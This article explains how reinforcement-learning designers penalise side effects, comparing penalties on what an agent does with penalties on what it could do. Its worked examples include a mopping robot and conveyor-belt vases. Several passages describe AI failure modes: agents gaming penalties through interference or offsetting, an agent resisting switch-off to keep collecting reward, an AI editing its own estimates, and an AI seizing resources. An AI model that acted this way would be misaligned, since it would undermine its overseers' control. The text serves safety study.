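# Penalising an AI agent for what it could do or for what it does

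## Doing harm and being able to do it

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or program, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent may do damage while completing it. Designers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, would prefer an office cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. In this case a penalty might apply before any damage is done, when the robot has only moved to a place from which it could easily soak the electronics.

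The bucket appears in a survey of ways to limit side effects, which are disruptions that the task does not call for. One proposal is to penalise change to the environment, so that the agent prefers ways of reaching its goal that leave everything else alone. Measuring change requires a baseline state for comparison, such as the office as it would look if the robot had stood still. A separate proposal, which the bucket illustrates, is to penalise influence, so that the agent stays out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects.

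Amodei and colleagues considered measuring an agent's influence by its empowerment, which is roughly the amount of control that its possible actions give it over its future state. Researchers usually reward empowerment, because agents that maximise it learn useful habits such as avoiding walls and picking up keys, but this proposal would penalise it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that the idea would not quite work as written. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If someone nearby writes down the agent's actions, the agent has maximum empowerment but very little impact. An agent penalised for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. These are objections to empowerment as a measure, and another measure might still provide a sensible penalty for the robot's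 position.

The proposals differ in what they penalise. An *execution penalty* depends on what the agent does or brings about. An *availability penalty* depends on what the agent could bring about if it chose to, whether or not it does.

### Why a list of harms is not enough

A designer worried about one particular accident has little need of either idea in its general form. If a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands in the way, the designer can attach a negative reward to knocking over the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task. Leike, Martic and colleagues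 (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems, also say that listing safety constraints explicitly is labour-intensive and brittle.

A penalty that works for one task might carry over to others, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be negative on average, because the way people have arranged their surroundings may already reflect what they want, and a disturbance moves things away from that arrangement. A particular change could still be harmless or useful, though, and some tasks consist of changing things.

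*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a reward function as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does, and revise the reward when they see a mistake. Revision helps if a factory robot has only gone to the wrong place, but if the robot has broken an expensive machine, it comes too late for every goal that needed the machine. A general penalty should therefore hold the agent back from large, irreversible steps while the designers are still finding out what they forgot to specify. This argument supports penalising harm done. It also gives some support to penalising dangerous positions, because a designer who notices the robot heading for the servers can still intervene.

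### States, actions, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the few standard concepts on which the penalties are based. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, s, and picks an *action*, a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, r. The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. For the cleaning robot, that would include where it stands, whether its bucket is full, and whether the servers are already wet.

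An agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means improving the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Because rewards may continue indefinitely, researchers usually multiply a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten more steps is worth about 35% as much. The closer γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent.

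Reward belongs to a single step. *Value* is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from some point onward:

- V(s) is the expected total from state s, if the agent follows its policy from there.
- Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

The letters have stayed the same, and Bista (2026) uses them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both quantities depend on the policy, and an availability penalty evaluates them for the best possible policy instead of the one the agent has. Turner and colleagues use *attainable utility* to mean the highest expected discounted reward that an agent could get if it pursued a given reward function. That function can be an *auxiliary reward*, which nobody asks the agent to pursue and which is used only to measure how well it could.

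Most of these methods also assume a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step, which the designer can compare other actions with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The no-op is harmless for a robot standing in a corridor, but if the robot is holding a heavy box overhead, suddenly doing nothing may cause harm.

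The penalty then enters the reward in a simple way:

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The number λ is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues write it as β and explain its purpose with two cases. In one, an agent hurrying from A to B would break a vase by taking the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. A weighted penalty can be larger than the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, yet smaller than the reward for making the omelette. The agent has no list of things it may break and distinguishes the two cases only by comparing the task reward with the penalty, so it may choose wrongly if either is badly set.

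The penalty also becomes part of what the agent maximises. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. A penalty can fail in the same way if the agent finds a way to lower it without reducing the danger.

### The robot, the bucket and the servers

An example with invented numbers makes the two penalties easy to compare. Nobody has run it as an experiment.

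A robot is carrying a full bucket of water to a floor it has to mop, and some servers stand near the direct route. Let d be the fewest moves in which the robot could spill water on the servers, counting the tipping of the bucket as the last move. Both routes to the floor start at d = 3. The short route passes right beside the servers, where the robot could spill water on them just by tipping the bucket (d = 1). The long route goes around them and stays at d = 3.

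To measure the robot's ability to spill, the designer writes an auxiliary reward that pays 1 on arrival in the spilled state and nothing afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9. If the robot did pursue this reward, its best policy would be to go straight to the servers and pour, and the payment would lie d moves away. The attainable utility of spilling is therefore 0.9^d:

| Moves from a spill (d) | Attainable utility of spilling |
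|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

The arithmetic follows the convention of Krakovna and colleagues, who value a state N steps away at γ^N. The textbook convention does not discount a reward on the next move, so it would give 0.9^(d−1). That would increase every figure in the table by the same factor and would not change how the routes compare.

These numbers measure how well the robot would do if spilling were its only aim, not how likely a spill is. At d = 1, the attainable utility is 0.9 both for a robot with no reason to pour and for one about to tip the bucket.

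Now let the robot take the short route and mop the floor without spilling a drop. Take an execution penalty of 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise, and a simple availability penalty equal to the total rise in the attainable utility of spilling along the way. (Counting only rises is one choice among several.) Before multiplication by the penalty weight, the charges are:

| What the robot does | Execution penalty | Availability penalty |
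|---|---|---|
| Long route, no spill | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, no spill | 0 | 0.171 |
| Short route, stops to spill | 1 | 0.171 |

The two penalties differ in the middle row, where the robot has come within one move of a spill but has not caused one. The execution penalty is therefore zero, while the availability penalty for getting that close is 0.171, the difference between 0.9 and 0.729.

The charge can change the robot's route. Suppose the short route earns 0.1 more in task reward because the robot finishes sooner, and ignore discounting of the charges. With the execution penalty, a robot that has no reason to pour and can predict its own movements takes the short route at any weight λ. It switches to the long route under the availability penalty once λ exceeds about 0.58, because 0.171λ is then greater than the 0.1 it would gain.

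Whether the detour is worth making depends on how far the designer trusts the robot's policy. If the robot will never spill, the detour slows the mopping for no benefit. But the robot may stumble, or a fault in the task reward may make pouring attractive after all, and then the two extra moves of distance leave some time to intervene. Turner and colleagues interpret λ as loosely expressing how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this literature, instead frame safety as the problem of getting an agent that has the power to cause harm to choose not to. Their framing takes that power as given, whereas an availability penalty is meant to reduce it as well. This is awkward for a mopping robot, because it needs the same bucket that threatens the servers to do its job.

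In the bottom row of the table, the robot that deliberately pours incurs the same availability penalty as the one that walks past. The robot can already cause a spill once it stands at d = 1, so pouring adds nothing to this penalty. A designer who relied on the availability penalty alone would discourage the robot from approaching the servers but add no further penalty for the spill.

Execution penalties also have drawbacks. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a trial in which language-model agents could grant favours to a requester, some of which harmed an absent team. When harmful favours were penalised, the rate of harm among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and requesters' success dropped by the same amount. Even a penalty aimed directly at the harmful act therefore left more than half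 of the harm in place and reduced cooperation. The bucket example is tidier because its robot responds perfectly to the penalty and knows in advance which action causes a spill.

### Taking the action away

Both penalties leave the robot able to pour. They reduce its reward for pouring, or for coming close enough to pour, but a large enough task reward can outweigh either penalty. A designer can instead remove the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a method called *shielding*, whose preemptive form does this with a separate component, the shield. At every time step, the shield removes actions that would violate a safety specification from the set of available actions and passes the rest to the agent. The agent in effect learns in a new environment where the unsafe actions do not exist.

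For the bucket robot, the shield would remove tipping at d = 1. If tipping is the only way to spill, no policy can reach the spilled state, so the attainable utility of spilling drops to zero everywhere. The robot may then take the short route without incurring either penalty.

That result depends on what the designer can verify. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that deleting actions guarantees safety only if the designer can check that every state a permitted action could lead to is safe and offers at least one action that keeps the system safe. This check requires a model of all the safety-relevant behaviour of the robot and its surroundings, including uncertainty. Suppose the floor beside the servers is slippery, so that moving or even standing still at d = 1 might spill the water. Then no action at d = 1 passes the check, so the step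 from d = 2 to d = 1 fails too, and the shield would keep the robot away from the servers. A hard rule can thus restrict positions as well as actions, without the designer having to weigh a penalty against the task reward.

Krasowski and colleagues say that these provably safe methods do not apply where no adequate model exists. The designer also needs a safety specification to check against, which is easy to write for one rack of servers and much harder for everything in an office that water could ruin. Penalties require less in advance, but an agent that learns from them can still try unsafe actions during training, and the finished policy comes with no formal guarantee. The two approaches can be combined. In experiments on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all the provably safe methods they tested kept the system safe,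 and that training went better when the agent also lost some reward each time the safety check intervened.

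## Penalising what the agent does

The simplest execution penalty is a fixed deduction for a specified event. For the bucket robot, the designer could put a moisture sensor in the server rack and subtract λ from the reward whenever the rack gets wet. As long as the rack stays dry, the robot can carry water, pass close to the servers and take any route without penalty.

Even this rule can penalise the robot for a spill it didn't cause. If a pipe bursts above the rack, the sensor registers water and the robot loses reward. The designer meant to penalise spills that the robot causes, so the penalty has to depend on the counterfactual of what would have happened without the robot's conduct.

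A fixed penalty also covers only the harms on the designer's list. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes how this list must grow with every increase in the AI's power. The designer of a powerful AI first forbids it to kill anyone, then has to forbid imprisoning people, and then has to rule out a loss of happiness or free will.

The alternative is to penalise the agent for any change from a baseline. The designer then doesn't have to list harms, but the penalty is only as good as the baseline and the measure of distance from it.

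### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind AIs far more powerful than a cleaning robot. Such an AI might pursue even a harmless-sounding goal, like making paperclips, by taking control of the Earth's resources. They propose that it should maximise

U = u − μR

where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty weight. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise it might accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain in u.

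One proposal measures an AI's impact against a baseline world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To make that world a real possibility, the start signal would travel along a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has a low impact if the world in which the signal gets through is not too different from the world in which the gas blocks it.

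Taken literally, no AI could meet that standard. Switching it on moves some particles, the disturbance spreads, and before long the two worlds differ in almost every physical detail. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world coarsely, with millions or billions of variables that are as varied as possible. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". Two worlds that give the same answer to every question count as the same world, and the penalty is

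R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. The AI estimates the probability of each possible list with the AI on and with the AI off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all the lists.

A toy version needs only two questions: does the exchange close higher, and is the pressure in Dhaka above average? The probabilities below are invented.

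| Exchange, pressure | AI off | AI filters spam | AI controls the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, high | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Up, low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Down, high | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Down, low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **R** | | **0.01** | **0.30** |

Nobody has to measure the variables, because they only determine which differences count, and the AI works from its own estimates. The definitions can also be rough. For example, "the closing figure" could mean the signal from one particular wire. But the designer has to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption.

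This is an execution penalty because R depends on what the AI is likely to bring about. If an AI could crash the exchange but never will, that ability adds nothing to R. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The penalty has to stop the AI while it is still gaining power, since an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to whatever value it wanted.

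Comparing probabilities also avoids penalising the AI for accidents that nobody could predict. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the outcome, but many other small things could have done so too, and the AI could not have predicted which candidate the breakfast would favour. The probability of Alice winning is therefore about the same with the AI on or off.

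R barely rises when an AI seizes control of one important thing, though the toy example is too small to show this. Suppose there are thirty independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way. They allow about a billion lists of answers, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI fixes one variable, half of the lists double in probability and the other half become impossible, but R, the largest gap, is still only about one in a billion. If it fixes all thirty, R is almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions, and adding up all the gaps would work better here, since the total would be 1 for one fixed variable and almost 2 for thirty. Naiff and Goel restate the idea as the expected size of the largest change in any single variable. That would register the seizure, but the designer then has to decide how many points on the exchange are equivalent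 to a given change in air pressure.

Another difficulty is that people want a useful AI to have some impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting its output. The AI would then compare only worlds in which the same message goes out, and in the worlds where it is off, a random message generator would produce that message. This blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe. They also imagine two AIs aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, one working out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little effect. Together they deflect the asteroid. In the same way, several AIs, each with a low impact, could do great damage together. Armstrong and Levinstein think that making each AI indifferent to the others would fix this, though they describe the fix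 as a patch.

Choosing the variables also reintroduces human values. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. A list of large physical objects is therefore not enough, and the variables have to reflect what people care about.

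### Which world to compare with

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI compares whole futures, but a reinforcement-learning agent usually receives a penalty at each step and needs a baseline for each one. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid environments designed to expose bad incentives.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. It works well as long as nothing else changes the environment. In a sushi environment designed by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way does not slow it down. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the environment cannot return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised for a change it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by removing the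 dish, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. They observed it when they combined this baseline with relative reachability, a measure of how much harder it has become to reach other states, but a penalty that counted missing dishes would create the same incentive.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction world, an agent that rescues it continues to be penalised for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. After collecting the reward, the agent can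 end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the vase breaks at step 3 if the agent does nothing. The penalty is 1 for each step at which the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other. An agent that takes the vase off at step 2 and leaves it there incurs a penalty of 18. If it puts the vase back, so that it breaks at step 6, the penalty is 3. The task reward is the same either way, so the agent scores higher by letting the vase break at any positive penalty weight.

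Krakovna and colleagues favour a variant of the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each change counts only at the step where the agent makes it, because it is part of the baseline from the next step on. After the rescue, the agent therefore has no further penalties to escape. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the same baseline for similar reasons: comparing with the starting state penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, and comparing with complete inaction lets penalties for one action accumulate.

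### Delayed effects

The plain stepwise baseline misses harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later, the vase is still intact both in the actual world and in the world where the agent did nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so it would break there as well.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the designer simulates a run of no-ops from the current state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks in the first run and survives in the second, so the agent is penalised as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. If any difference between the runs were penalised, the agent in the rescue case would receive one penalty for taking the vase off the belt and another for putting it back, so offsetting would only increase its total penalty.

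The designer must also choose how far ahead to compare the runs. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give the step k moves ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If the penalty records only whether the vase is broken, a vase that breaks n steps later and stays broken contributes γ^n. At γ = 0.9, that is 0.81 for a delay of two steps and 0.12 for a delay of twenty. The penalty is therefore much smaller for slow harm than for quick harm, unless the designer sets γ close to 1.

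Rollouts need a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. But rollouts can mislead even when the model is right. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent that jumps cannot land properly in the rollout, because the simulation allows it no further actions. The agent is then penalised for a fall it plans to avoid. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead of inaction.

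The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo things that the agent ought to undo. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the robot is penalised when it opens the door. This penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes the door, so it gives the robot no reason to close it.

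*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes returning to the inaction baseline, which does encourage the robot to close the door, and relying on the task reward to discourage bad offsetting. In the vase environment, the agent would receive a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt, so it would lose reward by breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore other damage done in those states. They add that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent still receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

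Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a short window and compares the result with doing nothing over the same window. The agent would then have a reason to close the door, but not to reverse changes it made long ago, which other people may now rely on.

All of these comparisons assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent is driving along a winding road. A no-op at any point would lead to a crash, so the baseline already includes the damage, and the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The inaction baseline fails too if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. It would be better to compare the agent with a policy of following the road, but then the designer has to know what safe driving looks like, and the penalty can't be reused unchanged for other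 tasks.

### When change is not harm

Even with a suitable baseline, a measure of change may penalise the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a reward for production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, while others produce toxic waste. The AI has a reason to prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty weight does not correct this preference, and if the weight is high enough, the AI shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

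Chaotic environments make the problem worse. If almost any movement changes the weather, comparing the outcome with one exact alternative history heavily penalises everything the agent does. The agent then does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, at which point the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues note that comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, should help, but as of 2021 they knew of no concrete method for doing so.

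*Counterfactual harm* is a measure that counts only changes that are worse from the point of view of the person affected. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, introduce it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that considers only outcomes has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

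To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare the agent's action a with a *default action*, written ā. In a simple case with a finite number of outcomes, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given that a led to y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

where U is the patient's utility, y is the actual outcome, and the sum runs over the possible alternative outcomes y*. The formula takes what actually happened, asks how the same patient would have fared under the default action, and counts the difference only if the patient would have been better off. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

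Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those it kills would have survived without it, so the expected harm is 0.1.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In each row, benefit minus harm equals the improvement over no treatment. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs the two equally, so it will accept more harm for an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore give the agent the objective U − λh, which puts extra weight on harm. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

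A penalty on all change from a do-nothing baseline would count a cure as a large departure, whereas counterfactual harm focuses on the patient and does not penalise a cure. The default action it compares against also need not be inaction. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, a passing bystander who does not treat a dying patient causes no harm, because the natural default for a bystander is not to treat. Although the patient also dies when a doctor fails to give the standard treatment, the doctor does cause harm, because the natural default for a doctor is to give it. The designer has to choose the default, and the formula offers no method for doing so.

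The designer may also have to decide which consequences count. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost his clubs even without Alice's theft, so she did him no harm if we simply compare the two outcomes. Richens and colleagues can instead hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which means she doesn't steal the clubs, and then Alice did harm Bob. But they also describe two cases that have the same causal structure and that people intuitively judge differently. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents someone else's bigger theft. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Most people would hold the other thief's behaviour fixed but not the torturer's, and an agent couldn't learn to do this from the causal model alone.

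Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level. They discuss an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, when doing nothing would have led to a much worse collision. If the default is the result of doing nothing, the car did not harm Bob. But Bob claims that he could have found a way to escape unhurt, and if that outcome is the default, the car did harm him. Beckers and colleagues regard such disagreements as disputes about the right default, and consider it an advantage that their definition makes them explicit. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition is too broad. It would hold an officer responsible for harming a drowning soldier by not attempting a rescue, even though an enemy sharpshooter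 would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried.

A fixed penalty for a named event is what Richens and colleagues call a *factual objective*, because it depends only on what happened. In *Counterfactual harm*, they prove that, under mild conditions on the user's preferences, every factual objective has some change in the environment after which the best policy under that objective does needless harm, meaning that another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the user. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change. For example, a designer could add an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 and get the right behaviour in the hospital where the agent trained, but the same penalty could lead to needless harm in a hospital where the treatments work differently. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is. Penalising counterfactual harm instead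 requires a causal model, because data on outcomes alone cannot show who would have lived without treatment.

With such a model, an agent can avoid harm while losing little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a published dose-response model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that maximised expected improvement in symptoms, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and expected improvement by only 2%.

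### Before the first accident

An execution penalty lets the bucket robot carry water past the servers, but it can still make the robot account for the risk of a spill. Suppose the short route still gives 0.1 more reward, and the robot correctly predicts that it will stumble and soak the servers on 5% of its trips past them. With a penalty of λ per spill, the expected penalty is 0.05λ per trip, so the robot takes the long route once λ exceeds 2.

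But this works only if the agent knows about the 5% chance of stumbling. If it has never stumbled on the short route and estimates the risk at zero, it will take that route however heavily spills are penalised, and there will be no sign that something is wrong until the spill happens.

The robot can learn to avoid minor accidents from experience. It may break a few cups during training, lose some reward, and become more careful. But it may never experience a rare catastrophe. If an accident happens once in 10,000 episodes and training lasts 5,000, there is a 61% chance that the agent finishes training without encountering one. In that case, even an enormous penalty for the accident has no effect on what the agent learns. The designer cannot cause real catastrophes for training, but a simulator can supply examples if someone included the right kind of accident.

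An agent that forecasts its penalty can avoid an accident it has never experienced. Inaction rollouts provide such a forecast for the steps they simulate, and Armstrong and Levinstein's AI estimates its penalty, R, before it acts. But this protection depends on the accuracy of the forecast. A rollout from the corridor will not predict a spill if the model leaves out the slippery floor. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, so if it can modify itself, it might also change the part that produces them. The two consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they do not find it fully reassuring.

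## Penalising what the agent could do

An availability penalty does not depend on whether the robot expects to stumble, but it needs a second counterfactual. Besides the baseline that execution penalties already use, the designer must work out what the agent would achieve under a policy it does not intend to follow. The mopping robot does not plan to wet the servers, but the penalty depends on how soon it would succeed if it tried.

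### A maximum over policies

In the mathematics, the second counterfactual appears as a maximum. The attainable utility of a reward function R in state s is

V_R(s) = max over π of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here the agent starts in s₀ = s and follows policy π, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum selects whichever policy would earn the most of R, and that policy may look nothing like the one the agent follows. The value of a single action contains the same maximum:

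Q_R(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V_R(s′)]

The agent takes action a once, arrives in s′, and follows the best policy for R from then on. In both formulas, the agent receives a state's reward while it is in that state.

In 2018, Alexander Turner introduced AUP in a post on his blog, TurnTrout, and explained the idea using money as an example. Attainable utility corresponds to the extra dollars someone could get within a year by acting optimally, rather than the dollars they already have.

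Because V_R is a maximum, it depends on the environment and the actions available to the agent, but not on its task or training. The penalty therefore still applies when the designer has misjudged the agent's policy.

A penalty on ability compares the agent's situation with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form for such comparisons:

penalty = Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

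The sum runs over the abilities x that the designer chose to measure, each weighted by w_x. The function f determines how gains and losses count. Relative reachability and AUP fit this form and differ mainly in which abilities they measure. Empowerment instead summarises everything the agent could do in one number.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce the value of being prepared, which empowerment is meant to quantify. Looking one step ahead, the formula is

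empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. The mutual information I is the average number of bits someone would learn about the agent's action by seeing the next state. If the actions don't affect the next state, seeing it gives no information about them, and empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states, empowerment is log₂ N bits.

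The maximum here is over probability distributions on actions, which matters because many actions may have the same result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits, because the second outcome would rarely occur. The maximising distribution makes the two outcomes equally likely and gives one bit, the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

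No agent has to act according to that distribution. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising policy as a way to score the state, not a model of anyone's behaviour. Their version looks several steps ahead and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. The earlier form fixed the whole action sequence in advance, which underrates an agent that can react to what it observes.

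By this count, a switch that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a desk lamp, while a lamp dimmer with 1,024 distinguishable settings gives it ten bits. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact.

For the bucket robot, this could reverse the intended effect. Suppose it can move in four directions or stand still in an open corridor, which gives it log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of one-step empowerment. When it is wedged against the server rack, it can only stand still or tip the bucket, which gives it one bit. A penalty on one-step empowerment would therefore favour the position beside the servers. Looking further ahead would change the numbers, but the measure would still count outcomes regardless of how bad they are.

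Empowerment also leaves out influence that the agent cannot perceive, because Salge and colleagues define it in terms of the agent's sensors. A robot that cannot detect wet servers gains no empowerment from being able to soak them. The designer can choose the sensor, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does by selecting the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. A sensor that registered only whether the servers were wet would focus the measure on the right danger, but the designer would then be listing harms again.

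Penalising a loss of empowerment instead of a high level of it would miss some damage. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys a vase on a conveyor belt and puts a sushi dish in its place. The agent loses one set of possible futures and gains another of the same size, so its empowerment may not change. To detect the loss, a measure has to track which states the agent can reach as well as how many.

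### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of one state, y, from another, x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π. This is the attainable utility of a reward that gives 1 when the agent reaches y, and it is 0 if the agent cannot reach y.

One could simply penalise an agent for making the baseline state harder to reach. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. In a grid environment from Leike and colleagues, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner for good. The agent can instead push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state this way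 either. Both moves incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter path and traps the box.

Relative reachability averages the loss over all states:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. Once the box is trapped, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so trapping it gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the right. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent with this penalty took the longer, safer path.

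Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore discounting and everything else. There are eight possible arrangements, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach them all. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the loss is 0.5. After two, the loss is 0.75, and after three it is 0.875. The penalty is larger for three broken vases than for one, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps using human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than to others.

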